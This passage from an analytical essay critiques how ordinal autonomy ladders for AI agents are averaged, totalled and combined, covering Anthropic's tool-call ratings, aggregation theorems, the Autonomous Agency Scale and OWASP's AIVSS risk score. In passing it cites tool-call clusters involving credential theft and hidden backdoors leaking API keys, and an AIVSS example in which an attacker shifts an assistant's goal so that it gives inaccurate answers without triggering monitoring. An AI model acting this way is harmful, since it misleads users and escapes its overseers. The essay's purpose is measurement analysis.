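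Percentage changes in the average aren't meaningful even if all the steps are equal. From January to April the average rises from 1.8 to 2.4, an increase of 33%. If Feng and colleagues had numbered the levels from 0, it would have risen from 0.8 to 1.4, an increase of 75%. The percentage changes because it divides the rise by the starting average, which depends on $f(1)$, the arbitrary number given to the lowest level. Equal steps would make the ladder an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, where percentage changes also depend on an arbitrary zero.

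### Totals and the zero point

People sometimes add levels instead of averaging them, for example to describe how much autonomy an organisation has given its agents in total. If two groups have the same number of agents, totals and averages rank them the same way. If the groups differ in size, the ranking by total also depends on the number given to the lowest level. Suppose one group has three agents at level 1, another has one agent at level 3, and every step equals 1. If level 1 counts as 1, both groups total 3, but if it counts as 0, the totals are 0 and 2.

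| Lowest level has the number | Total for three agents at the lowest level | Total for one agent two levels higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |

The single agent wins, ties or loses, depending on where the count starts. To see why, write $n$ for the size of the group and $N_k$ for the number of its agents at or above level $k$. Multiplying the share identity by $n$ gives

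$$\text{total} = n f(1) + \sum_{k=2}^{K} d_k N_k.$$

The term $n f(1)$ is the same for two groups of equal size, so it drops out when we compare their totals. For groups of different sizes it stays, and a high enough starting number gives the larger group the higher total whatever its agents' levels, while a low enough one gives it to the smaller group. If the levels ran from −10 to −6, five agents at the top would total −30, less than the −10 of one agent at the bottom. The order of the levels allows this numbering, though nobody would choose it, and Suppes and Zinnes's example of a legitimate renumbering starts at −5.

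A total for groups of unequal size therefore needs a true zero, a level at which an agent contributes nothing. Some ladders have a level that might serve, such as A.0 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ladder or L0 ("no autonomy") on Mirsky's, which runs up to L5. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites Mirsky's ladder as an example of an ordinal scale. If the bottom level has a value of 0 by definition, the term $n f(1)$ disappears, leaving only the steps between levels.

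Even with a fixed zero, the sizes of the steps between levels are unknown. With three agents at A.1 and one at A.3, the published numbers give each group a total of 3. Numbering the levels 0, 1, 4 and 9 gives 3 against 9, and numbering them 0, 2, 3 and 4 gives 6 against 4. By the same argument as for averages, one group's total on a ladder with a fixed zero is reliably higher than another's only when the group has at least as many agents at or above every level higher than zero, and more at or above some level. Here the group of three has more agents at or above A.1, but the group of one has more at or above A.2 and A.3.

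Adding levels on Mirsky's ladder can imply odd exchange rates between them. According to *Agents of Chaos*, an L2 agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks on its own, and an L3 agent can also tell when a situation is beyond it and hand control to a human. The paper places its own agents, which send email and run shell commands, at L2. Three such agents total 6, as do two L3 agents. Someone using the total as a rough guide to danger would have to treat the two groups alike, even though an L2 agent can be dangerous because it can't recognize when to hand over control, as an L3 agent can.

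It is also unclear what adding levels corresponds to. Adding weights has meaning because two objects placed together on a balance weigh as much as the sum of their weights. But two agents that each ask their user for approval do not combine into one agent that asks nobody when they run side by side. A total of levels might still track something useful, such as how many decisions people no longer make, but counting those decisions would be simpler.

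Averages avoid the problem of group size, but an average can rise simply because the less autonomous agents have left the group. Removing fleet B's two level 1 agents, for example, raises its average from 2.8 to 4.0 while its total falls from 14 to 12.

### Anthropic's ratings of a million tool calls

The most extensive published use of averaged autonomy ratings may be Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studies how customers use agents built on the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic could not reliably group outside developers' requests into whole sessions, so it looked at single tool calls, in which an agent takes one action such as running a command or sending a message. It randomly sampled 998,481 calls from the traffic of its API, through which developers connect their software to Claude.

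Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 covered actions that could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and calculated the mean of each rating for every cluster. These are some of the clusters it lists at the extremes:

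| Cluster of tool calls | Mean autonomy | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests that escalate privileges and steal credentials | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Automated checks of system health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Hidden backdoors that leak API keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Cryptocurrency trading for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

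Anthropic warns that it cannot tell real actions from simulated ones, and believes that many of the attempts to steal data were evaluations.

Many of the study's findings don't use the autonomy ratings. For example, a human seemed to take some part in 73% of tool calls, and only 0.8% of calls looked irreversible. Human involvement was more common on the simplest tasks (87% of calls) than on the most complex (67%). These findings are shares of calls, so renumbering the autonomy ratings wouldn't change them. It also wouldn't change how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works before it stops, since minutes have equal steps and a true zero.

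The ranking of clusters by mean rating depends on the sizes of the steps between ratings, and some parts of it depend on them much more than others. The post gives each cluster's mean but not the spread of its ratings, so we can only work out what is possible given the means. For example, the security tests average 8.3 and the health checks 8.0. If the security tests were all rated 8 or 9 and the health checks were all rated 1 or 10, the health checks would rank higher once the top two steps (8 to 9 and 9 to 10) were about a quarter larger than the others. A more ordinary mixture would take a larger distortion, but we cannot rule out this extreme one from the means alone.

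The health checks average 8.0 and the laboratory chemicals 2.9. This order would be easiest to reverse if every health check were rated 8, about a fifth of the chemical calls were rated 10 and the rest were rated 1. Even then, the chemical calls would move ahead only if each of the top two steps were about 13 times as large as every other step. The claim that the health checks are more autonomous than the laboratory calls is therefore safe in practice, although a strict reading of ordinal scales would not allow it without the full distribution of ratings.

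The steps between risk ratings may not be equal, because harm could easily grow faster towards the top of the scale, making the distance from 5 to 8 larger than the distance from 2 to 5. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the chemical calls had a risk of 5 and 20% a risk of 4, which gives their mean of 4.8, and that 60% of the medical-record calls had a risk of 2 and 40% a risk of 8, which gives their mean of 4.4. The medical-record cluster becomes the riskier one once each step from 5 to 8 is more than a third larger than each step from 2 to 5.

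Anthropic also reports that risk is concentrated at the low end of the scale and that autonomy varies more widely. The first claim could be about the share of ratings that are low. The second compares distances, so it depends on the step sizes of both scales. If the first few steps of risk are large and the middle steps of autonomy are small, the spread of the clusters could look quite different. Anthropic's observation that few clusters combine high risk with high autonomy is less sensitive to step sizes, but it relies on each cluster's mean ratings. If the numbers assigned to the levels change, a cluster whose calls all received much the same rating stays on the same side of any boundary, but one with very mixed ratings may cross it.

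Anthropic acknowledges that averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier", and the share identity limits how many top-rated calls an average can hide. On a scale from 1 to 10, the mean minus 1 is the sum of the shares of calls rated at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. The share rated 10 is the smallest of these nine, so it can't exceed a ninth of the mean minus 1. The system health checks have a mean risk of 1.1, so at most about 1% of those calls can have been rated 10. The cluster of bug fixes to live web applications has a mean risk of 3.6, which could come from calls all rated 3 or 4, or from 29% rated 10 and the rest rated 1. The share of calls above a chosen rating is more useful for judging how often an agent might cause substantial harm.

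In a footnote, Anthropic calls the scores "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements". It set no fixed criteria for each number, relied on Claude's general judgement, and says the scores are better for comparing actions than for reading any one score in absolute terms. This fairly describes an ordinal scale, which is enough to say that one tool call is more autonomous than another. The cluster means also need the differences between scores to be comparable. Claude may have spaced the scores evenly, as raters might tend to do when they have only the numbers 1 to 10 and no descriptions of them, but the post reports no test of this.

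A month later, Anthropic (2026) reported a trend based on a much smaller difference. The March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that Claude.ai users "granted more autonomy to the AI" in February 2026 than in November 2025. The average rose from 3.38 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Anthropic (2026) explained in the January edition that Claude produces this measure too, by answering questions about anonymised transcripts.

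Anthropic reports that the change is statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). The sample contained a million conversations from the website and the API, so even tiny changes will pass such a test. The test addresses sampling error, that is, whether the average of these particular numbers would differ again in another sample. It can't show that the average would also rise if the levels were numbered differently.

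Coursework also fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. If Claude tends to give personal conversations higher autonomy ratings than coursework, the average could have risen without any user treating Claude differently.

By the share identity, a rise of 0.03 means that the shares at or above levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 rose by 3 percentage points in total. If 3% of conversations moved up one level and nothing else changed, average autonomy rose on every numbering. But the average would also rise by 0.03 if the share at or above level 2 rose by 5 points and the share at level 5 fell by 2. Average autonomy then fell if the top step is more than two and a half times as large as the bottom one. The four shares for each month would show which happened.

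## What happens when levels from several ladders are combined

Researchers often give one AI system a level on each of several ladders. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, grade agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The resulting list of levels is the system's agency profile. Profiles are hard to rank, so people often add or average the levels into one composite score. This requires more assumptions than averaging many agents' levels on one ladder, because the levels describe different things.

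### Three assumptions behind a total

Suppose an agent is rated on two five-level ladders, the user-role ladder of Feng and colleagues and an imaginary ladder of reach. The reach ladder runs from an agent that can read a single folder (level 1) to one that can act anywhere on the internet (level 5). A profile of (2, 3) means level 2 on role and level 3 on reach.

Adding levels from two ladders assumes that the steps within each ladder are equal. Agents with profiles (2, 2) and (1, 3) both total 4. If we renumber the levels of both ladders as 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, which keeps them in the same order, the totals become 4 and 5, and the second agent is ahead. If we use 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 instead, the totals become 6 and 5, and the first agent is ahead.

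Even if the steps within each ladder are equal, a step on one ladder may be worth more than a step on another. Suppose two agents are at levels (3, 1) and (1, 3), where the second number is the level on the reach ladder. Their totals tie at 4, and they would still tie if both ladders were renumbered in the same way. But if the designer of the reach ladder had numbered its levels 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, its steps would still be equal and the totals would be 5 and 7. The original tie therefore depends on a common scale, the assumption that a given level number means the same amount on every ladder, so that renumbering one ladder requires renumbering the others in the same way.

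Doubling the numbers on a ladder has the same effect as doubling its weight, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone decides how many steps on one ladder are worth a step on another. Designers also change the weights when they divide a ladder more or less finely. If they split every level of reach into two, the same increase in an agent's reach adds two points instead of one.

A total also assumes compensation, meaning that a high level on one ladder makes up for a low level on another. Suppose both attributes were measured in the same units, so that the first two assumptions held. An agent at (5, 1) works without any user input but can only read one folder, and an agent at (3, 3) is in the middle on both. Both total 6. Someone worried about harms that need both independence and reach would rank the second agent higher, while someone who objects to an agent working unsupervised,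 however little it can touch, would rank the first higher. Better measurement would not settle their disagreement, which is about what the composite is for.

*Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009), a survey of ways to combine several scores into one, names these alternatives. A *conjunctive* rule never gives a result above the lowest score, so the result is high only if every score is high, as with "and". A *disjunctive* rule never gives a result below the highest score, so one high score is enough, as with "or". Averages fall between the lowest and highest scores and let a high score offset a low one. For the agents at (5, 1) and (3, 3), the minimum gives 1 and 3, the maximum gives 5 and 3, and the average gives 3 and 3.

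### Why a geometric mean is only a partial remedy

One way to limit compensation is to multiply scores instead of adding them. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines ten attributes, including autonomy, planning and memory, into an index by taking a weighted geometric mean:

$$C = \left(\prod_x x^{w_x}\right)^{1/W},$$

where $x$ runs over the ten scores, $w_x$ is the weight of each score and $W$ is the sum of the weights. Each score lies between 0 and 1. A system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.3 with equal weights, whereas a system with 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.5, although their ordinary averages are the same. A zero on any weighted attribute makes the whole index zero.

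These scores come from quantities such as the number of actions an agent takes without interruption, not from levels on a ladder. Chojecki converts them to the range from 0 to 1 using two anchors for each attribute. The lower anchor $L$ is a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned single agent, and the upper anchor $U$ is a target, such as the performance of an expert team. A raw result $r$ becomes $(r-L)/(U-L)$, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

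Moving the upper anchor multiplies every system's score on that attribute by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same as long as no score reaches the cut-off. Moving the lower anchor can change the ranking. Suppose one system has raw results of 0.8 and 0.4 on two equally weighted attributes, and another has 0.6 and 0.5. With anchors at 0 and 1, the products are 0.32 and 0.30, so the first system leads. If the lower anchor for the second attribute moves to 0.2, the scores on that attribute become 0.25 and 0.375, the products become 0.20 and 0.225, and the second system leads.

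The conversion is linear, so it can absorb only changes of unit and zero, and only if the anchors change too. Chojecki nevertheless lists invariance under monotone transformations "absorbed by" the conversion as a property of the index. With both lower anchors at 0, squaring the raw results on the second attribute gives products of 0.128 and 0.150, which also puts the second system ahead. The index also depends on the choice of weights, which by default are 1.5 for self-revision, 0.5 for embodiment and 1 for each of the other eight attributes. The paper recommends publishing the anchors and keeping them fixed while a leaderboard runs, which makes the comparisons consistent but does not show that the anchors are right.

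### Rules that use only the order of the levels

If the numbers on the ladders record only order, a rule for combining them should give the same ranking under any renumbering that preserves that order. Which rules do so depends on whether the ladders share a common scale. Mathematicians have worked out both cases, and Marichal and Mesiar (2009) survey the results in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*.

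If the ladders share a scale, any renumbering must be the same for all of them. The main result for this case applies to rules that meet two ordinary conditions: raising a system's level on one ladder never lowers its composite, and a system with the same level on every ladder gets that level as its composite. When levels can take any value in a range without fixed endpoints, the rules that meet these conditions and rank systems the same way after every common renumbering are exactly those that use only minimum and maximum. With three ladders, one such rule takes the higher of the first two levels, then the lower of that result and the third level.

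A composite must always equal one of the levels that go into it. Suppose instead that a rule gives a composite of 4 to an agent with levels 3 and 5. An agent with levels 4 and 4 also gets 4, so the two agents tie. If both ladders are then renumbered so that 4 becomes 4.5 while 3 and 5 stay the same, the first agent's composite is still 4, but the second agent's is now 4.5. The renumbering has broken the tie without adding any information about either agent.

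The combining rule can use only the order of the levels to decide which one to pick. If two sets of levels are in the same order, renumbering can turn one into the other, so the rule must pick from the same ladder in both. With two ladders, the rule has to choose one ladder for when the first level is higher and one for when the second is higher, which gives four possible rules: the first level, the second level, the minimum and the maximum. With more ladders there are more cases, and some combinations of choices are excluded because a higher level must never lower the composite.

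The mode, or most common level, fails this condition. Applying the same renumbering to every ladder never changes how the mode ranks agents, if ties go to the lowest of the tied levels. But an agent with levels 1, 3 and 3 gets a composite of 3, and if one of the 3s rises to 4, all three levels tie and the composite falls to 1, even though the agent became more autonomous on one ladder and less autonomous on none.

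Designers often also want a symmetric rule, meaning that swapping an agent's levels between two ladders makes no difference. This leaves only the order statistics, which are the lowest level, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. If the number of ladders is odd and the rule must also treat the high and low ends of the scale in the same way, only the median remains.

### When each ladder has its own scale

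Most ladders come with no evidence that they share a scale. A 3 for the user's role and a 3 for reach are both the middle of a list of five, but either list could have been longer or shorter. Marichal and Mesiar report that, for levels without fixed endpoints, a composite keeps its ranking however each ladder is separately renumbered only if it depends on one ladder alone or is the same for every system. This result holds without the two conditions above.

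With two ladders, one agent may be higher on role and another higher on reach. By renumbering each ladder separately without changing its order, we can turn this pair's levels into those of any other pair that conflicts in the same way. A rule whose ranking doesn't depend on the numbering must therefore settle all such conflicts alike: always in favour of role, always in favour of reach, or always as a tie.

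If two systems tie whenever each is higher than the other on one ladder, neither ladder can affect the composite. With levels written as (role, reach), an agent at (2, 1) ties with one at (1, 2), which ties with one at (2, 0). So (2, 1) and (2, 0) have the same composite despite their different levels of reach. The same argument works for role. A symmetric rule can't favour either ladder, so it must produce these ties and give every system the same composite.

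If role always takes priority over reach, reach can at most break ties between agents with the same role level. A composite score that worked this way would need a separate interval of the number line for every role level, and when levels vary continuously, there are too many intervals to fit.

Combining several attributes requires more than ordinal information. If every attribute is on a ratio scale with its own unit, for example, the continuous rules that give the same ranking when the units change are products of powers, such as a weighted geometric mean. This is why the upper anchors in Chojecki's index do not affect the ranking, while the lower anchors affect it because they set the zeros.

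### Ladders with only a few levels

The theorems above concern levels that vary continuously, or rules that must work on ladders of any length. Real ladders usually have five or six levels, so the theorems can have exceptions there.

If every ladder has only two levels, such as "no" and "yes", and all ladders number them the same way, the system with more "yes" answers always has the higher total, provided the systems answer the same number of questions. With three levels, the ranking can depend on the numbering. On two ladders with levels 0, 1 and 2, the profiles (0, 2) and (1, 1) tie. If the levels become 0, 1 and 3 on both ladders, the totals are 3 and 2, but if they become 0, 2 and 3, the totals are 3 and 4.

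Two short ladders with separate scales can also be combined by using one to break ties in the other. With levels from 1 to 5, the formula 10 × role + reach gives a two-digit number that ranks agents by role and uses reach only between agents at the same role level, so role decides every comparison in which the two ladders disagree. Renumbering the ladders might require a multiplier larger than 10, but the ranking rule would stay the same.

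A designer can also skip arithmetic and write a table that gives a combined level for each pair of levels. For two ladders with $k$ levels each, Marichal and Mesiar count $k^{k^2}$ possible tables whose results also lie on a $k$-level ladder. With five levels, that is $5^{25}$, or about 300 quadrillion. Only the four rules given earlier carry over to ladders of any length. The other tables depend on what particular levels mean, and need new entries if someone splits a level in two.

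Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a table of this kind for efficacy, combining an agent's causal impact with the type of environment it operates in. An agent in a "mediated" environment can affect the outside world only through people.

| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
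| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If we leave out the column for agents that only observe and number the three rows and three remaining columns from 1 to 3, each entry in the table is the row number plus the column number minus 1. Going up one level of impact therefore always offsets going down one level of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept this trade-off, and describe a constrained agent in a physical environment as on a par with an intermediate one in a mediated environment. They add that the weights of the environments may need adjusting for particular uses.

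Writing the table out makes these judgements easy to inspect. A reader might doubt that an agent with complete control of a simulation, which operators can often reset, belongs at E.3 with an agent that makes small changes in the physical world. The designers could then lower that one cell to E.2 without changing the others, whereas with a formula they would have to change the numbers for a whole row or column.

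Real ladders can also differ from those in the simplest theorems by having a fixed bottom level. The column for agents that only observe shows E.0 in every environment. Rules that treat the bottom level specially can remain valid after renumbering, even when the ladders have separate scales. For example, a composite could be zero for any agent that only observes and otherwise equal the environment level. Both ladders then affect the composite, but no level on one makes up for a level on the other.

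### The Autonomous Agency Scale

A composite published in July 2026 gives enough detail to test all of this. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, rates AI systems on seven dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Level 0, "dormant", means the system does nothing without direct input.
- Level 1, "responsive", means it reacts only to explicit triggers.
- Level 2, "conditioned", means it follows preset rules or schedules.
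- Level 3, "contextual", means it adapts to its surroundings.
- Level 4, "self-directed", means it acts from its own internal state.
- Level 5, "sovereign", means it sets and revises its own goals.

The scale rates every dimension twice. The Active rating covers what a system does during a task or conversation that a user started, and the Ambient rating covers what it does when idle. To reach Ambient level 4, a system must pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test. The rater asks what the system would do if all prompts, schedules and outside events were removed, and a system that would do nothing can reach level 3 at most.

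Presgraves rated six systems. Claude Code, Manus and Hermes are agents that carry out tasks, ChatGPT and Siri are consumer assistants, and Airi is a companion that runs continuously. The table gives each system's Active level followed by its Ambient level.

| Dimension | Airi | Hermes | Manus | Claude Code | Siri | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Autonomy | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
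| Temporal Persistence | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Environmental Agency | 4 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Social Agency | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Creative Agency | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Self-Awareness | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Goal Formation | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
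| Average | 3.71 / 3.86 | 2.43 / 1.86 | 2.43 / 0.71 | 2.29 / 0.57 | 1.71 / 0.29 | 1.57 / 0.86 |

The Active averages rank Airi first, then Hermes and Manus in a tie, then Claude Code, Siri and ChatGPT. The Ambient averages give a different order: Airi, Hermes, ChatGPT, Manus, Claude Code, Siri.

Both rankings stay the same under any order-preserving recoding that treats all seven dimensions alike. The place-by-place check for stochastic dominance that we used for fleets of agents confirms this. Claude Code's Active levels sort to 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and Siri's to 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, so Claude Code's average is higher whatever the sizes of the steps. Each neighbouring pair in both rankings also keeps its order, except that Hermes and Manus have identical Active levels and tie on every numbering.

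The median is one of the few symmetric rules that would be safe for any set of profiles on a common scale, but it loses most of this information. The Active median is 4 for Airi and 2 for the other five systems. For these six systems, the averages happen to be just as safe and separate them better.

The sorted lists compare Claude Code's second-highest level, a 3 on Cognitive Autonomy or Goal Formation, with Siri's second-highest, a 2 on dimensions such as Temporal Persistence. This comparison needs a scale common to all the dimensions. The dimensions share six level names, which gives some reason to assume such a scale, but the tests for reaching a level differ greatly between them. At level 2, Temporal Persistence requires a system to retrieve data from earlier sessions by fixed database queries, while Social Agency requires it to contact people on a schedule or by rule. Level 1 on Temporal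 Persistence means that a system can keep track of a single session, while level 1 on Self-Awareness means that it has no internal model of itself.

If we renumber the levels of each dimension separately, keeping their order, one system is sure to keep its lead over another only if it is at least as high on every dimension. Claude Code and Siri have no fixed order in either band, because Siri is higher on Temporal Persistence and Claude Code is higher on other dimensions. With all other steps equal to 1, Siri's Active average overtakes Claude Code's if the step from level 1 to level 2 of Temporal Persistence is worth more than 5. In the Ambient band, the order changes once the first two steps of Temporal Persistence are each worth more than 2. Someone who wants an assistant that remembers them between conversations might well value those two steps that highly.

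In the Active band, ChatGPT also has no fixed order relative to Claude Code. In the Ambient band, Siri has none relative to ChatGPT, Manus or Claude Code. These five are the only such cases among the 15 pairs in each band, and Temporal Persistence causes all of them. Siri's only Ambient level above 0 is a 2 on that dimension. Presgraves attributes Siri's idle activity to background indexing on the device, and says it is debatable whether this counts as something the agent does. Without that rating, Siri would be at the bottom of the Ambient ranking however the dimensions were recoded.

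Airi is rated at least as high as every other system on every dimension in both bands, so its first place does not depend on how the levels are numbered or weighted. But Presgraves, who developed Airi, made all the ratings, and a different rater might have ranked the systems differently. Presgraves rated Airi after about eleven months of use, and the other five systems from documentation and product behaviour as of May 2026. Nobody has tested whether other raters would agree.

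Airi's high Ambient levels also depend on how we interpret its internal timer. The paper treats the timer as only giving the system time to run, while the system's internal state determines what it does. A rater who saw the timer as a schedule would cap the affected dimensions at level 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's Ambient ratings of 4, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14. Airi would still rank first, but only just ahead of Hermes at 1.86.

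#### Comparing the gaps between the two bands

The paper's main finding is that agents built for tasks do much more during a task than between tasks, as measured by the gap between their Active and Ambient averages. Manus and Claude Code have the same gap, 12/7 (about 1.71). We can see what this equality depends on by counting how many times each step between levels enters the gap, using the same steps for all dimensions.

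| System | Step 0 to 1 | Step 1 to 2 | Step 2 to 3 | Step 3 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Siri | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Manus and Claude Code differ only on Temporal Persistence, where Manus goes from 1 to 2 and Claude Code from 0 to 1. If $d_1$ is the step from 0 to 1 and $d_2$ is the step from 1 to 2, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{Manus}} - \text{gap}_{\text{Claude Code}} = \frac{d_2 - d_1}{7}.$$

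The gaps are equal only if moving from dormant to responsive is as big a change as moving from responsive to following a schedule. If the first step is bigger, Claude Code has the larger gap. Siri's published gap is smaller than either, but it becomes the largest of the three if the first step is more than three times as large as the others. So on a common scale, the sizes of the steps can change the ranking of the systems by gap but not by average.

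The direction of a gap between two averages can be more reliable than its size. Presgraves reports that Airi is the only system with a higher average in the Ambient band than in the Active band. Airi's levels differ between the bands only on Goal Formation, where Ambient is 4 and Active is 3, so the Ambient average is higher under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. But the two averages were equal until 16 July 2026, when Presgraves raised the Ambient level from 3 to 4, nine days after re-scoring all six systems, citing capabilities that Airi gained in June.

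The claim that Airi is the only system with a higher average when idle (the Ambient average) than when active depends on a common scale across dimensions. ChatGPT is at level 1 on Cognitive Autonomy and Creative Agency when active, but at level 2 when idle because it can run scheduled tasks and overnight research. If the step from 1 to 2 on those two dimensions were more than 3.5 times as large as every other step, ChatGPT's Ambient average would also be higher than its active average.

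Presgraves keeps the Active and Ambient averages separate, partly because nobody has established how much idle time should count relative to active time. The paper also acknowledges that averaging within a band assumes equal gaps between levels and equal weight for each dimension, neither of which anyone has established. It calls the full profile "the more meaningful output".

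## A published risk score that adds autonomy levels, recomputed

Presgraves publishes a full profile alongside the averages, so a reader can ignore the averages. In computer security, a total of agent ratings can go straight into the score a company uses to decide which flaws to fix first. OWASP, a foundation whose volunteers write guidance on software security, published such a score, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), in *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks v0.8*.

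Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The security vendor Spektion still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026, and no later version seems to have come out. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the system originally averaged a standard severity score with a second figure. An average can fall below the standard score, which may be odd for a system meant to show that agents make flaws worse. Version 0.8 uses a different formula.

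### From ten ratings to one score

The starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used standard that rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. AIVSS takes the CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for the agent that contains the flaw. To find the uplift, an assessor rates the agent on ten factors, each with three levels numbered 0, 0.5 and 1. These are three of them:

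| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human is always in the loop | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools, or none | Can read and write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within one session | Long-term memory across sessions |

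The other seven cover control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, changes of identity, work with other agents and self-modification. If $F$ is the sum of the ten ratings, then

$$\text{uplift} = (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T, \qquad \text{AIVSS} = (\text{CVSS} + \text{uplift}) \times M.$$

The uplift therefore raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. $T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. $M$ is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP rounds the result to one decimal and uses the CVSS bands, which are Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

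OWASP works through ten examples, all with $T = 0.97$ and $M = 1$. In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant, which starts to give inaccurate answers without triggering monitoring alerts. The flaw alone has a CVSS score of 2.1 (Low). The assistant gets 1 on six factors, 0 on three and 0.5 on autonomy, so $F$ is 6.5. The uplift is $(10 - 2.1) \times 0.65 \times 0.97 = 4.98$, which brings the total to 7.08, rounded to 7.1 (High).

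The 0.5 for autonomy contributes 0.38 of those points. Without it, the score would be 6.7 and would fall in the Medium band. OWASP rates the assistant's autonomy as partial because the attacker has to keep talking to it, but the rubric defines "partial" as acting alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work.

### What the sum takes for granted

The formula assumes that moving from 0 to 0.5 adds as much risk as moving from 0.5 to 1, and that each step adds the same amount of risk on all ten factors.

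Equal weights also fit poorly with OWASP's own lists of the highest-impact factors for each type of risk. For untraceability, the failure to keep records of what agents did, OWASP lists opacity, identity and unpredictability. But the formula gives the same weight to natural-language control, which OWASP rates 0 in its untraceability example because it plays no part in the logging failure. If we averaged only the three listed factors and used that in place of $F/10$, the example's score would rise from 8.3 (High) to 9.1 (Critical). This weighting is extreme, and OWASP does not propose it. But equal weighting is also a choice, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone which is closer to the truth.

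How much a step in autonomy adds to the score also depends on the flaw. Going from partial to full autonomy adds 0.38 to the score for goal manipulation, where the gap to 10 is 7.9, and only 0.03 to the score for tool misuse, where the gap is 0.6. OWASP intends minor flaws in powerful agents to gain the most.

OWASP describes agent capabilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but its formula adds instead of multiplying. A harmless flaw, with a CVSS score of 0, would therefore score 6.3 in the online assistant, whereas multiplying would give 0. For cases like goal manipulation, OWASP advises constraining the agent, because patching the flaw will not lower the score much. That may be good advice, but the formula would lead to it even if the flaw were harmless.

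### The ten examples with a different middle rating

OWASP describes the factor ratings as a "defined ordinal scale". If so, any number between 0 and 1 could stand for the middle rating. We can keep 0 and 1, so that the sum still runs from 0 to 10, and recalculate the ten examples with the middle rating set first to 0.25 and then to 0.75.

Either number is defensible. A company might think an agent confined to a sandbox is nearly as safe as one that always asks permission, which would put partial autonomy closer to 0 than to 1. Another might think memory within a single session gives an attacker most of what long-term memory would.

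The 0.5 column shows the published scores. We calculated the 0.25 and 0.75 columns from OWASP's ratings and formula. C, H and M stand for Critical, High and Medium.

| Example | CVSS | Factors rated 1 | Factors rated partial | Score at 0.25 | Score at 0.5 (published) | Score at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9 | 1 | 9.9 C | 10.0 C | 10.0 C |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8 | 2 | 9.9 C | 9.9 C | 10.0 C |
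| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6 | 1 | 9.7 C | 9.7 C | 9.8 C |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7 | 2 | 9.6 C | 9.7 C | 9.8 C |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 6 | 4 | 9.1 C | 9.4 C | 9.6 C |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7 | 1 | 9.2 C | 9.3 C | 9.4 C |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 6 | 3 | **8.9 H** | 9.2 C | 9.4 C |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6 | 3 | 8.5 H | 8.9 H | **9.2 C** |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 5 | 3 | 7.9 H | 8.3 H | 8.6 H |
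| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6 | 1 | **6.9 M** | 7.1 H | 7.3 H |

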